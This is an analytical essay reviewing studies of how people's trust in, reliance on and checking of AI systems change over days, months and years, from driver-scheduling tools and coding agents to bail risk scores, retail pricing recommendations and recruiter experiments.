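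In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 ride-hailing and delivery drivers a tool that recommended which hours to drive and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it on seven days within a two-week period. They had more at stake than most experimental participants, because a bad recommendation about when to work costs them money. Their trust in the tool and willingness to rely on it for planning depended on how accurate its estimates seemed. Both could therefore rise for one driver and fall for another after the same number of days, depending on how much each had earned.

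Chen and colleagues tested four versions of the earnings estimate:

- an average for the week
- an average for each day
- a range for the week, from a pessimistic to an optimistic figure
- the same range, with wording about what a driver following the schedule earns on average, rather than what "you" will earn

The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making the tool's uncertainty visible, but ranges raised it. This may be because a driver who has a poor week sees that the result was still within the range and doesn't count it as the tool's mistake. Daily estimates and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they had little trust in it, so reliance again differed from trust. The ranking of the versions is tentative because each had an average of only about 13 drivers.

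If novelty were the main reason people like generative AI, their ratings should fall as they get used to it. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) tested this with 12 people who used an AI system in ten sessions over three weeks. The system took them through seven steps to write the opening post of a social media thread explaining a technical topic, such as language models, to the general public. An earlier study with ten users had found that the system made the writing less mentally demanding, but that study had only a single 60-minute session.

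Participants took a little over four sessions, on average, to become familiar with the system, trying out what it could do and working out which parts were useful to them. Afterwards they rated it 12.1 percent more useful than before. The gain came mainly from one feature, which let them edit the instructions the system sent to the language model. They rated this feature 11.4 percent more useful, while their ratings of the others didn't change. They used it to keep the output relevant, steer the style and skip work they didn't need. A one-hour study would have ended before most of them had found out how much editing the instructions helped.

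However, all 12 participants had agreed to write ten posts with the system, so Long and colleagues measured how useful people found a tool they had committed to using. High ratings under those conditions don't show that people would keep using the tool after the study.

A much larger trial separates the effect of repeated chatbot use from that of personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the model kept no information between sessions. For another, it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for a third, it had a description of them drawn from a questionnaire. Repeated exposure affected how competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did.

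A single-session comparison of two chatbot designs could therefore find a small difference while missing a larger change that comes with a few days of use. But the trial can't fully isolate the effect of exposure. All participants had five days of conversations, so there was no group without them for comparison, and the topic changed each day. Relationship advice also rarely has a correct answer, so participants who came to see the model as competent weren't judging it by how often it had been right. Akbulut and colleagues tested for overreliance by seeing whether people would accept impossible suggestions from the AI, but they did this only after the last session, so the results can show differences between the groups but not change over the week.

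A better opinion of an AI teammate doesn't necessarily mean better teamwork. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a simulated spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Ten teams were all human. In 12 others, the third pilot was "Alice", a trained human expert whom the researchers presented as an advanced AI. Over three sessions, participants came to rate Alice higher for leadership, helpfulness and trust, but the teams with Alice passed fewer rings than the all-human teams, and her teammates made more steering movements and talked less.

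The difference in rings passed between the human teams and the teams with Alice was not statistically significant in the first session (p = 0.11), but it was in the second and third (p = 0.003 and 0.001). A one-session version of this experiment would have reported no clear effect of believing that a teammate is an AI. The evidence that the gap widened is weaker, because there were only 22 teams and neither kind changed significantly from session to session. Qin and colleagues also ran the human teams first and the teams with Alice in a second phase, with new participants, so some of the difference may come from who happened to take part in each.

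### Ten months in which willingness fell

The experiments so far lasted days or weeks, and each used a system the researchers chose. Surveys cover longer periods and whatever AI people use, but they rely on self-reports rather than observed behavior. WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarizes a six-wave study of more than 1,000 people in the United States, in which willingness to delegate tasks to AI and disclose information to it fell over ten months. The decline was largest for personal activities, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed roughly stable.

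The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed the same Americans every two months from September 2024 to July 2025, and documents the panel in its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*. Luther and Kimmerle explain in *Handing over the Pen?* how the panel measured delegation. Participants read eight personal and professional writing tasks and chose how much AI assistance they would want for each on a four-point scale. In the first wave, people who saw AI as more trustworthy and more humanlike were willing to delegate more.

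WRKdefined gives the direction of the changes but not their size, so the fall may have been slight. It interprets the result as calibration, in which people learn what AI is good for and adjust their use. This would explain why use for personal and professional writing changed in different directions. For example, someone may find after a few months that AI writes decent project updates but hollow birthday messages.

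But public attitudes toward AI may have changed as well. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two survey waves, from before and after the boom, and reports that far fewer people in the later wave wanted AI to make decisions with humans stepping in only when needed. In hiring, however, the share who wanted this rose slightly, from about 18 to 20 percent. If the public became warier of AI, a panel of AI users would show falling willingness even if their own experience had no effect on it. The products also changed during those ten months. Isolating the effect of experience would require comparing the panel with first-time users on the same date, as Wang and Baiocchi propose.

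Lower willingness also doesn't mean less use. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports that the share of the Tübingen panel who used AI rose from 76 percent in the first wave to 89 percent in the sixth. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a similar split among 114 people tracked for more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. Only 41 percent of them reported more dependence at the end than at the start, so a minority accounted for the rise. People may stop having strong feelings about a tool once it is part of their routine.

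### Which way reliance goes, and who is left to measure

In these studies, whether reliance rises or falls depends mostly on what people find out about the AI and whether they can do anything about its weaknesses, not on time alone. Reliance fell where the advice was poor and people had a chance to notice. It rose, or people's opinion of the AI improved, where the AI was better than its users or where users could adapt it to their needs. Reliance was most stable late in the 18-day study and in professional writing over ten months. Most of these results come from separate studies with different measures, so this pattern is a reasonable guess that no single experiment has tested.

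Dropout could distort all of them, though not always in the same direction.

| Study | Change over time | What dropout could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chacón Hiriart and colleagues, 18 days | Use of a bad algorithm fell, then levelled off | If the people who trusted it least left early, the levelling off is partly an illusion |
| Chacon and colleagues, nine days | Engineers used a bad algorithm less and less | If the most disappointed engineers left, the real fall was steeper |
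| Lee and colleagues, three sessions | Initial estimates moved towards a good AI | If people who disagreed with the AI didn't return, the movement looks too large |
| Chen and colleagues, seven days of use | Trust followed perceived accuracy | If drivers with bad estimates gave up, the link looks too weak |
| Long and colleagues, ten sessions | Rated usefulness rose | With 12 people, losing one or two critics would raise the average |

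Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed one of the five daily sessions, which left 992 people in their results. Participants who found the model incompetent had a reason to drop out, although the pay of $20 an hour and a bonus for finishing encouraged them to stay.

Of the 1,007 people in the first wave of the Tübingen panel, 514 answered the sixth and last. Average education fell from 4.37 to 4.15 on a six-point scale. Participants gave their education in the first wave, so the average fell because of who left, and the 493 people who had left by the last wave must have averaged about 4.6. Dropout may also explain part of the rise in AI use. For dropout to explain all of it, 60 percent of users but only 23 percent of non-users would have had to stay to the end, so it is more likely that some non-users left and others started using AI.

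The loss of non-users probably doesn't explain the fall in willingness to delegate. People who use AI are probably more willing to delegate to it than people who don't, so losing non-users should have pushed the average up, and the real decline may have been larger. The loss of more educated participants could have biased the result in either direction. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* avoids part of the problem by comparing each panel member with their own average over time, but its conclusions still apply best to people willing to answer six surveys about AI.

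Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52 percent (11 of 21 people) in the first wave to 96 percent (22 of 23) in the last. But some people left and others joined between waves, and the second wave had 36 people. At least two people in the last wave, and possibly many more, weren't in the first. In a sample this small, that turnover could account for much of the rise. Some participants surely did start using AI every day, but the percentages alone can't show how many.

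## How does reliance change over months in real workplaces?

Workplace records cover longer periods than most experiments, and the people in them have jobs and reputations at stake. In four closely studied cases, reliance changed in different directions. Programmers gave a coding agent more freedom as they gained experience, and logistics experts came to trust a planning system despite its faults. Judges in Kentucky gradually relied less on risk scores. Pricing managers at the fashion retailer Zara followed recommendations more often after the company changed what they saw on the screen.

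These changes are hard to explain because companies and courts rarely keep a comparison group of newcomers. Someone who relies on a system more after a year may have learned where it is good, or may just have formed a habit of accepting its output. Their employer may have changed what it rewards, or the supplier may have changed the system. Dissatisfied users may also have left, which would distort average reliance.

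### Programmers who approve less and interrupt more

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands, rather than only suggesting code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could switch on full auto-approve to let it act without asking, and they could interrupt it while it worked.

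| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

*A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.*

Auto-approval and interruptions can both rise because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise the agent. A new user who reviews each step can refuse a request to delete the wrong file, so they have little need to interrupt. Someone who has switched on auto-approve has to stop the agent while it is running. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

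This change of method probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If the mix of sessions were all that had changed, users would have to interrupt about 21 percent of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1 percent in the others to produce the averages in the table (assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns). A difference that large seems unlikely. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' coding-agent sessions, the interruption rate varies only from 3.5 to 5.2 percent depending on how much of the code the agent writes. Experienced users therefore probably interrupt more even within the same kind of session. Anthropic suggests they may be attempting harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in.

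Harder tasks could also explain some of the auto-approval. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so a programmer who takes on bigger projects may switch on auto-approve without trusting the agent any more.

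Users who stop approving each request may also give up less checking than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they approve requests without reading them, since most are probably for safe, routine commands. But it does mean that the average user who stops approving requests loses only three refusals per hundred, and how much that matters depends on what they were refusing.

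### Are the experienced users the same people?

Selective survival is a serious problem for the Claude Code results. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the results on February 18, 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Comparing new users with experienced ones therefore means comparing everyone who tried the product with those who used it most heavily.

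The invented example below reproduces both trends even though no individual changes. It assumes that four in five new users are casual users who stop long before their 750th session.

| | Share of new users | Sessions auto-approved | Turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users, who leave early | 80% | 15% | 4% |
| Heavy users, who stay | 20% | 40% | 9% |
| Average among new users | | 20% | 5% |
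| Average after 750 sessions | | 40% | 9% |

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as steadily growing trust, but the curve would look the same if casual users gradually dropped out. Separating the two explanations would require comparing heavy users' later sessions with their own first sessions. Dropout is unlikely to account for the entire rise, since it would be surprising if nobody had learned anything in 750 sessions, but the averages don't show how much of the rise comes from learning.

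A larger dataset solves this problem only if it follows people over time. In a later report on how expertise affects the use of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages 1.7 sessions per person, which is too few to measure much change over time for most of them.

Among Anthropic's own staff, a more stable group than its customers, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the rise among customers, because the staff figure is interventions per session over calendar time, while the customer figure is interruptions per turn by experience. By December, staff had four more months of practice, but they were also working with a better system.

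Some evidence suggests that the tool's improvement only partly explains the change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to let the agent run. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's possible explanations include an influx of new users, as the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and a return from hobby projects to more limited work tasks after the holidays. Either could have shortened the turns without existing users trusting the agent less.

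Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from the default setting. New users had to approve actions unless they changed the setting, and some may have only later discovered an option they would have wanted from the start. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which Claude Code works for longer without asking, the default on most of its plans. If Anthropic repeated its study with people who joined after that, it would probably find a smaller difference between new and experienced users, even if experience affected their trust just as much.

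### Did the interruptions catch the errors that mattered?

Anthropic's data are not enough to answer this question, because they count interruptions but not the errors users missed. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7 percent of cases, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves. If the proportions are similar among experienced users, those users interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3 percent of turns.

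The technology news site The Decoder interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. A rise from 5 to 9 percent nearly doubles the rate but leaves 91 percent of turns uninterrupted. Whether 9 percent is enough depends on how many of the other turns contained serious errors and whether someone found those errors later.

In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users corrected the agent afterward on about 46 percent of prompts, far more often than they interrupted it. The correction rate was about the same in every way of working, including "vibe coding", where the agent writes all the code. But vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of changes that the person and the agent wrote together, and 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone. Some of this difference may come from the projects, since people may vibe-code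 prototypes whose security doesn't matter to them. Still, because vulnerability rates differed so much while correction rates didn't, how often people correct the agent is a poor measure of what they catch.

### Logistics experts who overrule correct plans

Usage logs record what people did but rarely why. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts, including truck drivers, about an AI planning system the experts had worked with for several years, in some cases since its introduction. Kahr and colleagues then looked for recurring themes in the interviews. The freight company DB Schenker supported the work.

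The experts had come to trust the system over time, although they could point out its flaws. Newcomers in the camouflage experiments, by contrast, lost trust sharply after seeing errors. Someone who has used a system for years no longer expects perfection and may know which mistakes to look out for. In her 2025 doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, Kahr combines these interviews with several controlled experiments and concludes that people become more tolerant of errors as they grow familiar with a system. She adds that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. For example, a planner might stop being bothered by late deliveries without learning that the system underestimates loading times at one depot, and so be unable to correct for it.

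Attempts to improve the system sometimes damaged trust. Frequent changes and inconsistent behaviour made it harder for the experts to understand the system and feel in control of it. An update that makes the AI more accurate could therefore make the team perform worse for a while if the planners' knowledge of its weaknesses is out of date. For example, the planner who always adds 20 minutes at that depot would add them to a plan that is already correct.

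The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct to protect their colleagues' well-being. Suppose the most efficient plan gives the same driver the hardest route every day. A planner who changes it makes the schedule less efficient, so an experiment that scored only efficiency would count the change as underreliance. But the planner may have known the AI was right about efficiency and decided that the driver's well-being mattered more.

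Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed people there. Workers deliberately overruled the AI's forecasts for two kinds of reason. Some used what they could see and sense on the spot, which the AI didn't consider, and this could make a forecast more accurate. Others acted on motives that were central to their craft but had little to do with economic efficiency. More experience with the AI wouldn't necessarily reduce either kind of overruling, so if people in a workplace still overrule the AI after several years, their reliance on it may have stopped changing.

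Interviews are a good way to discover motives like these, which a researcher might not have thought to put in a questionnaire. They can't establish how much trust rose, how often people overrode the system or whether reliance rose along with trust. Interviewees also have to remember how they felt several years ago, and they may describe their early doubts differently now that the system is part of their job. The interviews covered only people who had kept working with the system, so if others disliked it enough to change jobs, growing trust would look more common than it was.

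Unlike the interviews, one of the experiments in Kahr's dissertation was controlled, but it covered a much shorter period. Participants did a delivery-planning task in four sessions over two weeks, while the AI's performance, its presentation and the task's uncertainty varied. Across her studies, Kahr found that trust and reliance were related but changed differently over time, and that early experiences could keep people relying on the AI too much or too little for a while after its performance changed. The experts' growing trust therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were also following more of the system's plans.

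### Judges who went back to their old ways

Selective survival is less of a problem when people can't stop receiving the advice. In 2011, a Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges received a score for each defendant's risk of being rearrested or failing to appear in court, but they could still decide differently. Even a judge who ignored every score stayed in the court records, unlike a programmer who gives up on a coding agent and disappears from its usage data.

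In 2018, Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, studied the effects of the law. The law initially changed how judges set bail, with a larger effect for defendants whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk, but more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). An evaluation that covered only the early months would therefore have found an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained less than five years later.

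Stevenson describes the judges as going back to their prior ways, which suggests habit. A new law may change people's routine for a while, but the old routine returns when their attention moves elsewhere. Incentives probably made it easier for the judges to go back. According to The Intercept, nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. A judge may also expect more criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone who would have caused no trouble.

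Learning is another possible explanation, though judges get misleading feedback. A judge may hear about it when a defendant with a low score commits a crime after release, but nobody finds out whether a detained defendant with a low score would have been arrested again. Even an accurate tool will sometimes give a low score to someone who reoffends, so judges could lose confidence in it because they see these mistakes but not the ones they would have avoided by following it.

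Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in 2013, so judges in 2016 weren't responding to the same scores as judges in 2011. Some of the judges had presumably changed as well. It would be useful to compare experienced judges with newly appointed ones in the same year. If the new judges ignored the scores just as often, the cause would more likely be the courts' shared practice than each judge's own experience with the tool.

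Evidence from a second court system makes it less likely that the change of tool was the main cause. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia judges who received predictions of future offending when sentencing people for felonies. The risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones, but the judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges in both court systems could disregard the advice, so these results don't show what would happen in a workplace where a manager checks whether employees follow the system.

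### Pricing managers and what they see on the screen

Reliance can also rise without a more accurate algorithm or a stricter rule. Zara's decision support system recommends how far to cut prices in clearance sales, and managers can choose different prices. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) used data from seven clearance campaigns to study when managers departed from the recommendations, and by how much. Fashion clearance campaigns usually happen twice a year, so seven would take about three years. The managers therefore gained experience in short bursts, and could forget what they had learned in the months between campaigns.

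Managers followed the system more closely when it predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the campaign. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to managers noticing stock and sales more than revenue, which the system was designed to increase. Suppose a shop can sell all 100 of its coats at €40 or 80 of them at €60. The higher price brings in €4,800 instead of €4,000 but leaves 20 coats unsold. A manager who mainly watches the stock will be tempted to cut the price further than the system recommends.

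Zara made two changes to draw the managers' attention to revenue, and both adherence and revenue increased, although the underlying optimization stayed essentially the same. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study, showing the old measures in a new way wasn't enough, and the system had to emphasize the revenue goal. Adherence rose in large part because managers could now see what the algorithm was meant to achieve, but a researcher who saw only the increase might have concluded that they were gradually learning to trust it.

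The managers had also gained experience by the time the screen changed, so learning may explain some of the increase. Those responsible for countries where Zara owned the stores had started to consider one of the new measures on their own before the system displayed it. When Zara added it to the screen, their adherence rose only slightly, as one would expect if the information itself mattered, because they had less to learn from the new display.

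When there were more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores were more likely to depart from the system's recommendations, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow them more. Busy managers may fall back on whatever takes the least effort, which could be an old rule of thumb for some and the system's recommendation for others. Differences in incentives between company-owned and franchised stores could also matter. In either case, adherence measured only in a quiet week would differ from adherence measured at the height of a sale, even if the managers' trust in the system hadn't changed.

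## When do people stop checking the AI's work?

Zara's records show whether managers followed a recommendation, but not how carefully they checked it first. A manager who checks every recommendation and finds it right leaves the same record as one who accepts them all unread, until the AI makes a mistake. Complacency means checking an automated system less after it has proved reliable. It is hard to study because the more reliable a system is, the fewer mistakes it makes for people to catch or miss.

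### Why a good record leads to less checking

A run of correct outputs lowers the error rate that the user expects. Checking takes time and effort, so it seems less worthwhile as errors seem less likely, and the user's attention moves to other work. The next error then gets through. A simple rule describes when checking is worth the trouble:

check if: chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking

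Suppose that checking a draft takes two minutes and that putting right a missed error takes an hour. Checking then pays if more than one draft in 30 contains an error. With a 95 percent accurate AI, accepting a draft unread costs three minutes on average, so it is better to check. With a 99 percent accurate AI, it costs 36 seconds, so it is better not to. (This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, checking pays only when more than one draft in 15 is wrong.)

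Users don't know the chance of an error and have to estimate it from what they have seen. Suppose a user initially expects the AI to be right 90 percent of the time, and this belief counts as ten observations under Bayesian updating. After 20 correct drafts in a row, the user would put the chance of an error at one in 30 and stop checking. If the AI is really 95 percent accurate, about 36 percent of new users would find no errors in their first 20 drafts and stop, even though checking was still worth their time.

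Once people stop checking, they also stop finding errors, so they have no reason to revise their estimate of the error rate. If they count every unread draft as correct, after another 100 drafts they would put the error rate below 1 percent, although about five of the 100 were wrong. People who expect too many errors keep checking and find out that there are few, so too much trust is more likely to last than too little, at least where errors stay hidden. Users notice when a program crashes, but a wrong dose in a discharge letter may go unnoticed for weeks.

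### Evidence from the cockpit

The founding experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), predates modern AI. In it, 40 people spent four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

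After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied. Most participants in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues had finished all 60 cases by then.

When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people caught the automation's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was, so tiredness or boredom alone can't explain the result. They seem to have neglected the automation only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. The constant condition also included automation with a consistently low catch rate, and the account above doesn't predict that people would neglect that too. Perhaps people check again when a system's behaviour changes, and a steady system doesn't prompt them to, even if it fails often.

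In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that it overlaps heavily with automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves. If they are right about practice, more months with a system won't necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes.

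People also miss things because those things are rare or because they have been watching for a long time. On a personal blog, Voss recounts two well-known results. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection fell by 10 to 15 percent within the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe found that observers searching images missed about 7 percent of common targets but at least 30 percent of rare ones.

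Miss rates also rose as targets became rarer in a modern data labelling study, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). In one condition where 10 percent of items were targets, people missed more than half of them. Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote doesn't help at that point, because if each of three people independently misses 60 percent of the targets, the majority vote misses 65 percent. A 95 percent accurate AI makes mistakes on 5 percent of items, which is half as often as those targets appeared, so a reviewer may miss many of the mistakes even without trusting the AI at all.

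### Recruiters with a better AI

If people check less when they expect fewer errors, a better AI could make a team perform worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how this could happen. A recruiter sees an AI's signal about a job candidate and can either follow it or spend effort C to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so the effort is worthwhile only if the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter would check a candidate with a 70 percent chance of being good, but would accept one with a 95 percent chance without checking and be wrong one time in 20.

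In this model, the team makes perfect decisions with a useless AI, because the recruiter always investigates, and with a perfect AI, because it makes no errors. Errors get through only when the AI's quality is between these extremes, so making a weak AI more precise can make the team less accurate. Real recruiters can't find out the truth by trying harder, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains if effort only improves their accuracy.

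To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications and decided whether the candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, which included the candidates' real scores. Recruiters reviewed four applications alone and eight with feedback and whatever AI their group had. The results below come from the 32 they then reviewed without feedback. Dell'Acqua told them in advance how accurate their AI was.

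| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Complementarity gap | | about 0 | −11 points | −15 points |

*Calculated from Dell'Acqua's estimates for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.*

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly took longer, spending about 11 seconds more on each application than those with the 85 percent accurate one. Both groups opened about the same number of sections in each application, so those with the weaker AI didn't use the extra time to uncover more information. The effect on accuracy is uncertain. The one-percentage-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52), though the gap was closer to significance on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending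 on the controls).

Retellings have made the result sound stronger. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's figures, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

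The complementarity gap also makes it harder to describe the recruiters as asleep at the wheel. Those with the 85 percent accurate AI were right about 74 percent of the time, but would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Per hundred applications, they overruled about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. They may have put in too little effort to overrule the AI well, but they hadn't handed the decision over to it.

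Dell'Acqua also found little change over the hour. The two AIs had nearly the same effects on accuracy in the first 16 scored applications as in the last 16. Compared with no AI, the weaker AI added about 12 seconds to the time people spent at first and about 8 by the end, but both estimates are imprecise. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time checking an AI when they know it is better, but weak evidence that checking declines as correct outputs accumulate.

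### Why 30 trials barely test checking

Dell'Acqua's 85 percent accurate AI made about five mistakes in 32 applications, which gave each recruiter several chances to catch one. A better system would have given them hardly any. If errors occur independently, the chance of meeting at least one is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − accuracy^(number of trials)

The median experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had 30 trials. To see whether someone checks the AI's work less over time, a researcher needs that person to face at least one error early and another late, which is much less likely than facing a single error.

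| AI accuracy | Average errors in 30 trials | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 79% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 26% | 2% |

With a 99 percent accurate AI, three participants in four would never see it make a mistake. Their results would look excellent whether they had checked every output or none. To estimate the share of people who miss an error to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 96 people who each face one, which means recruiting about 370 participants. A single person would need about 300 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error.

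The same system produces errors steadily in daily use. A doctor who accepts 20 drafts a day would see about one faulty draft a week, after about 99 good ones. A 30-trial study provides very little evidence about how the doctor will treat that faulty draft.

Researchers usually get around the shortage of errors by making the AI less accurate. In the insect experiment by Nourani and colleagues, 21 of 40 labels were wrong. This gives plenty of data on errors, but under the rule above it also changes how much checking is sensible. Someone who should check every output at a 20 percent error rate may have good reason to check very few at 1 percent, so their alertness in the laboratory doesn't show that they would stay alert at work. A participant who misses errors when half the outputs are wrong has a problem other than complacency, since the AI was never reliable enough to earn their trust.

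### Checking the output of language models

Recent studies have found that people check a language model's work less as a session goes on, but it is hard to tell from these studies whether the cause is complacency or fatigue. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants planned and ran analyses as a series of connected steps that language models carried out. Early on, they often checked intermediate results, for example by redoing a calculation by hand. In the second half of the session, they checked less and accepted outputs that looked plausible.

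Participants also reported more trust by the end, rating this tool 5.5 out of 7, though their earlier rating of 3.6 was for language models in general. Higher trust and less checking are consistent with complacency, but participants were also tired and rushing to finish, and either could have reduced checking without any change in trust. They rated their own habit of verifying at 5.3 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the decline in checking.

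Judgement can get worse within 30 items for reasons that have little to do with relying on an assistant. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that people judging news items detected 71.2 percent of the fakes among their first ten responses, but 60.9 percent among responses 21 to 30. The comparison pools everyone's responses, so some of the fall could come from which people dropped out. Still, the fall is large enough that any study of whether people check AI's work less over time needs a comparison group doing the same work without AI.

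This decline doesn't always happen. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges read pairs of texts and picked the one they thought a human had written. Their accuracy was almost the same in the early, middle and late thirds of a session, but it was close to chance, so it had little room to fall. The people judging news items also stayed at about 56 percent accuracy when asked whether an AI had written the item.

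Some people check an AI's work less from the start, before it has any track record. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed an AI had made it. Researchers who find little checking at the end of a session therefore need to know how much there was at the beginning. A direct test of complacency would also have to vary how many correct outputs people see before an error, and none of these studies did.

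### Is it a fault to check less?

People can miss errors without being careless. Someone who reads only the drafts where a mistake would be serious will miss any mistakes in the rest, but may be using their time well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people who worked with AI agents described checking more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some also described lapses that they hadn't noticed at the time. "Complacency" describes those lapses better than it describes a programmer's deliberate decision to switch on auto-approve.

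Surveys usually don't show whether people check less because the risk is low or because they are busy. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, of whom 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70 percent of the outputs line by line, and those who trusted AI more checked less (a correlation of −0.31). They may have skipped routine letters and read anything that mentioned a drug, or they may have skipped whatever they were too busy to read. The second possibility is worrying because 64 percent of these users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety.

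People may also be reluctant to admit that they check less. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 4 of 65 radiologists agreed that they looked less thoroughly at a scan after the AI had found no bleeding. The paper warns against treating this as a measure of complacency, since respondents may have given the answer that made them look professional.

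Whether less checking is reasonable also depends on who a missed error harms. If an employee saves two minutes by skipping a check and a customer loses an hour to the error, the employee has no personal reason to check. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, tested the role of accountability in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In one, 200 people played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two were wrong: one claimed the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on all orders. Some participants learned that they would have to justify their decisions to a manager, while others only had to do a basic check.

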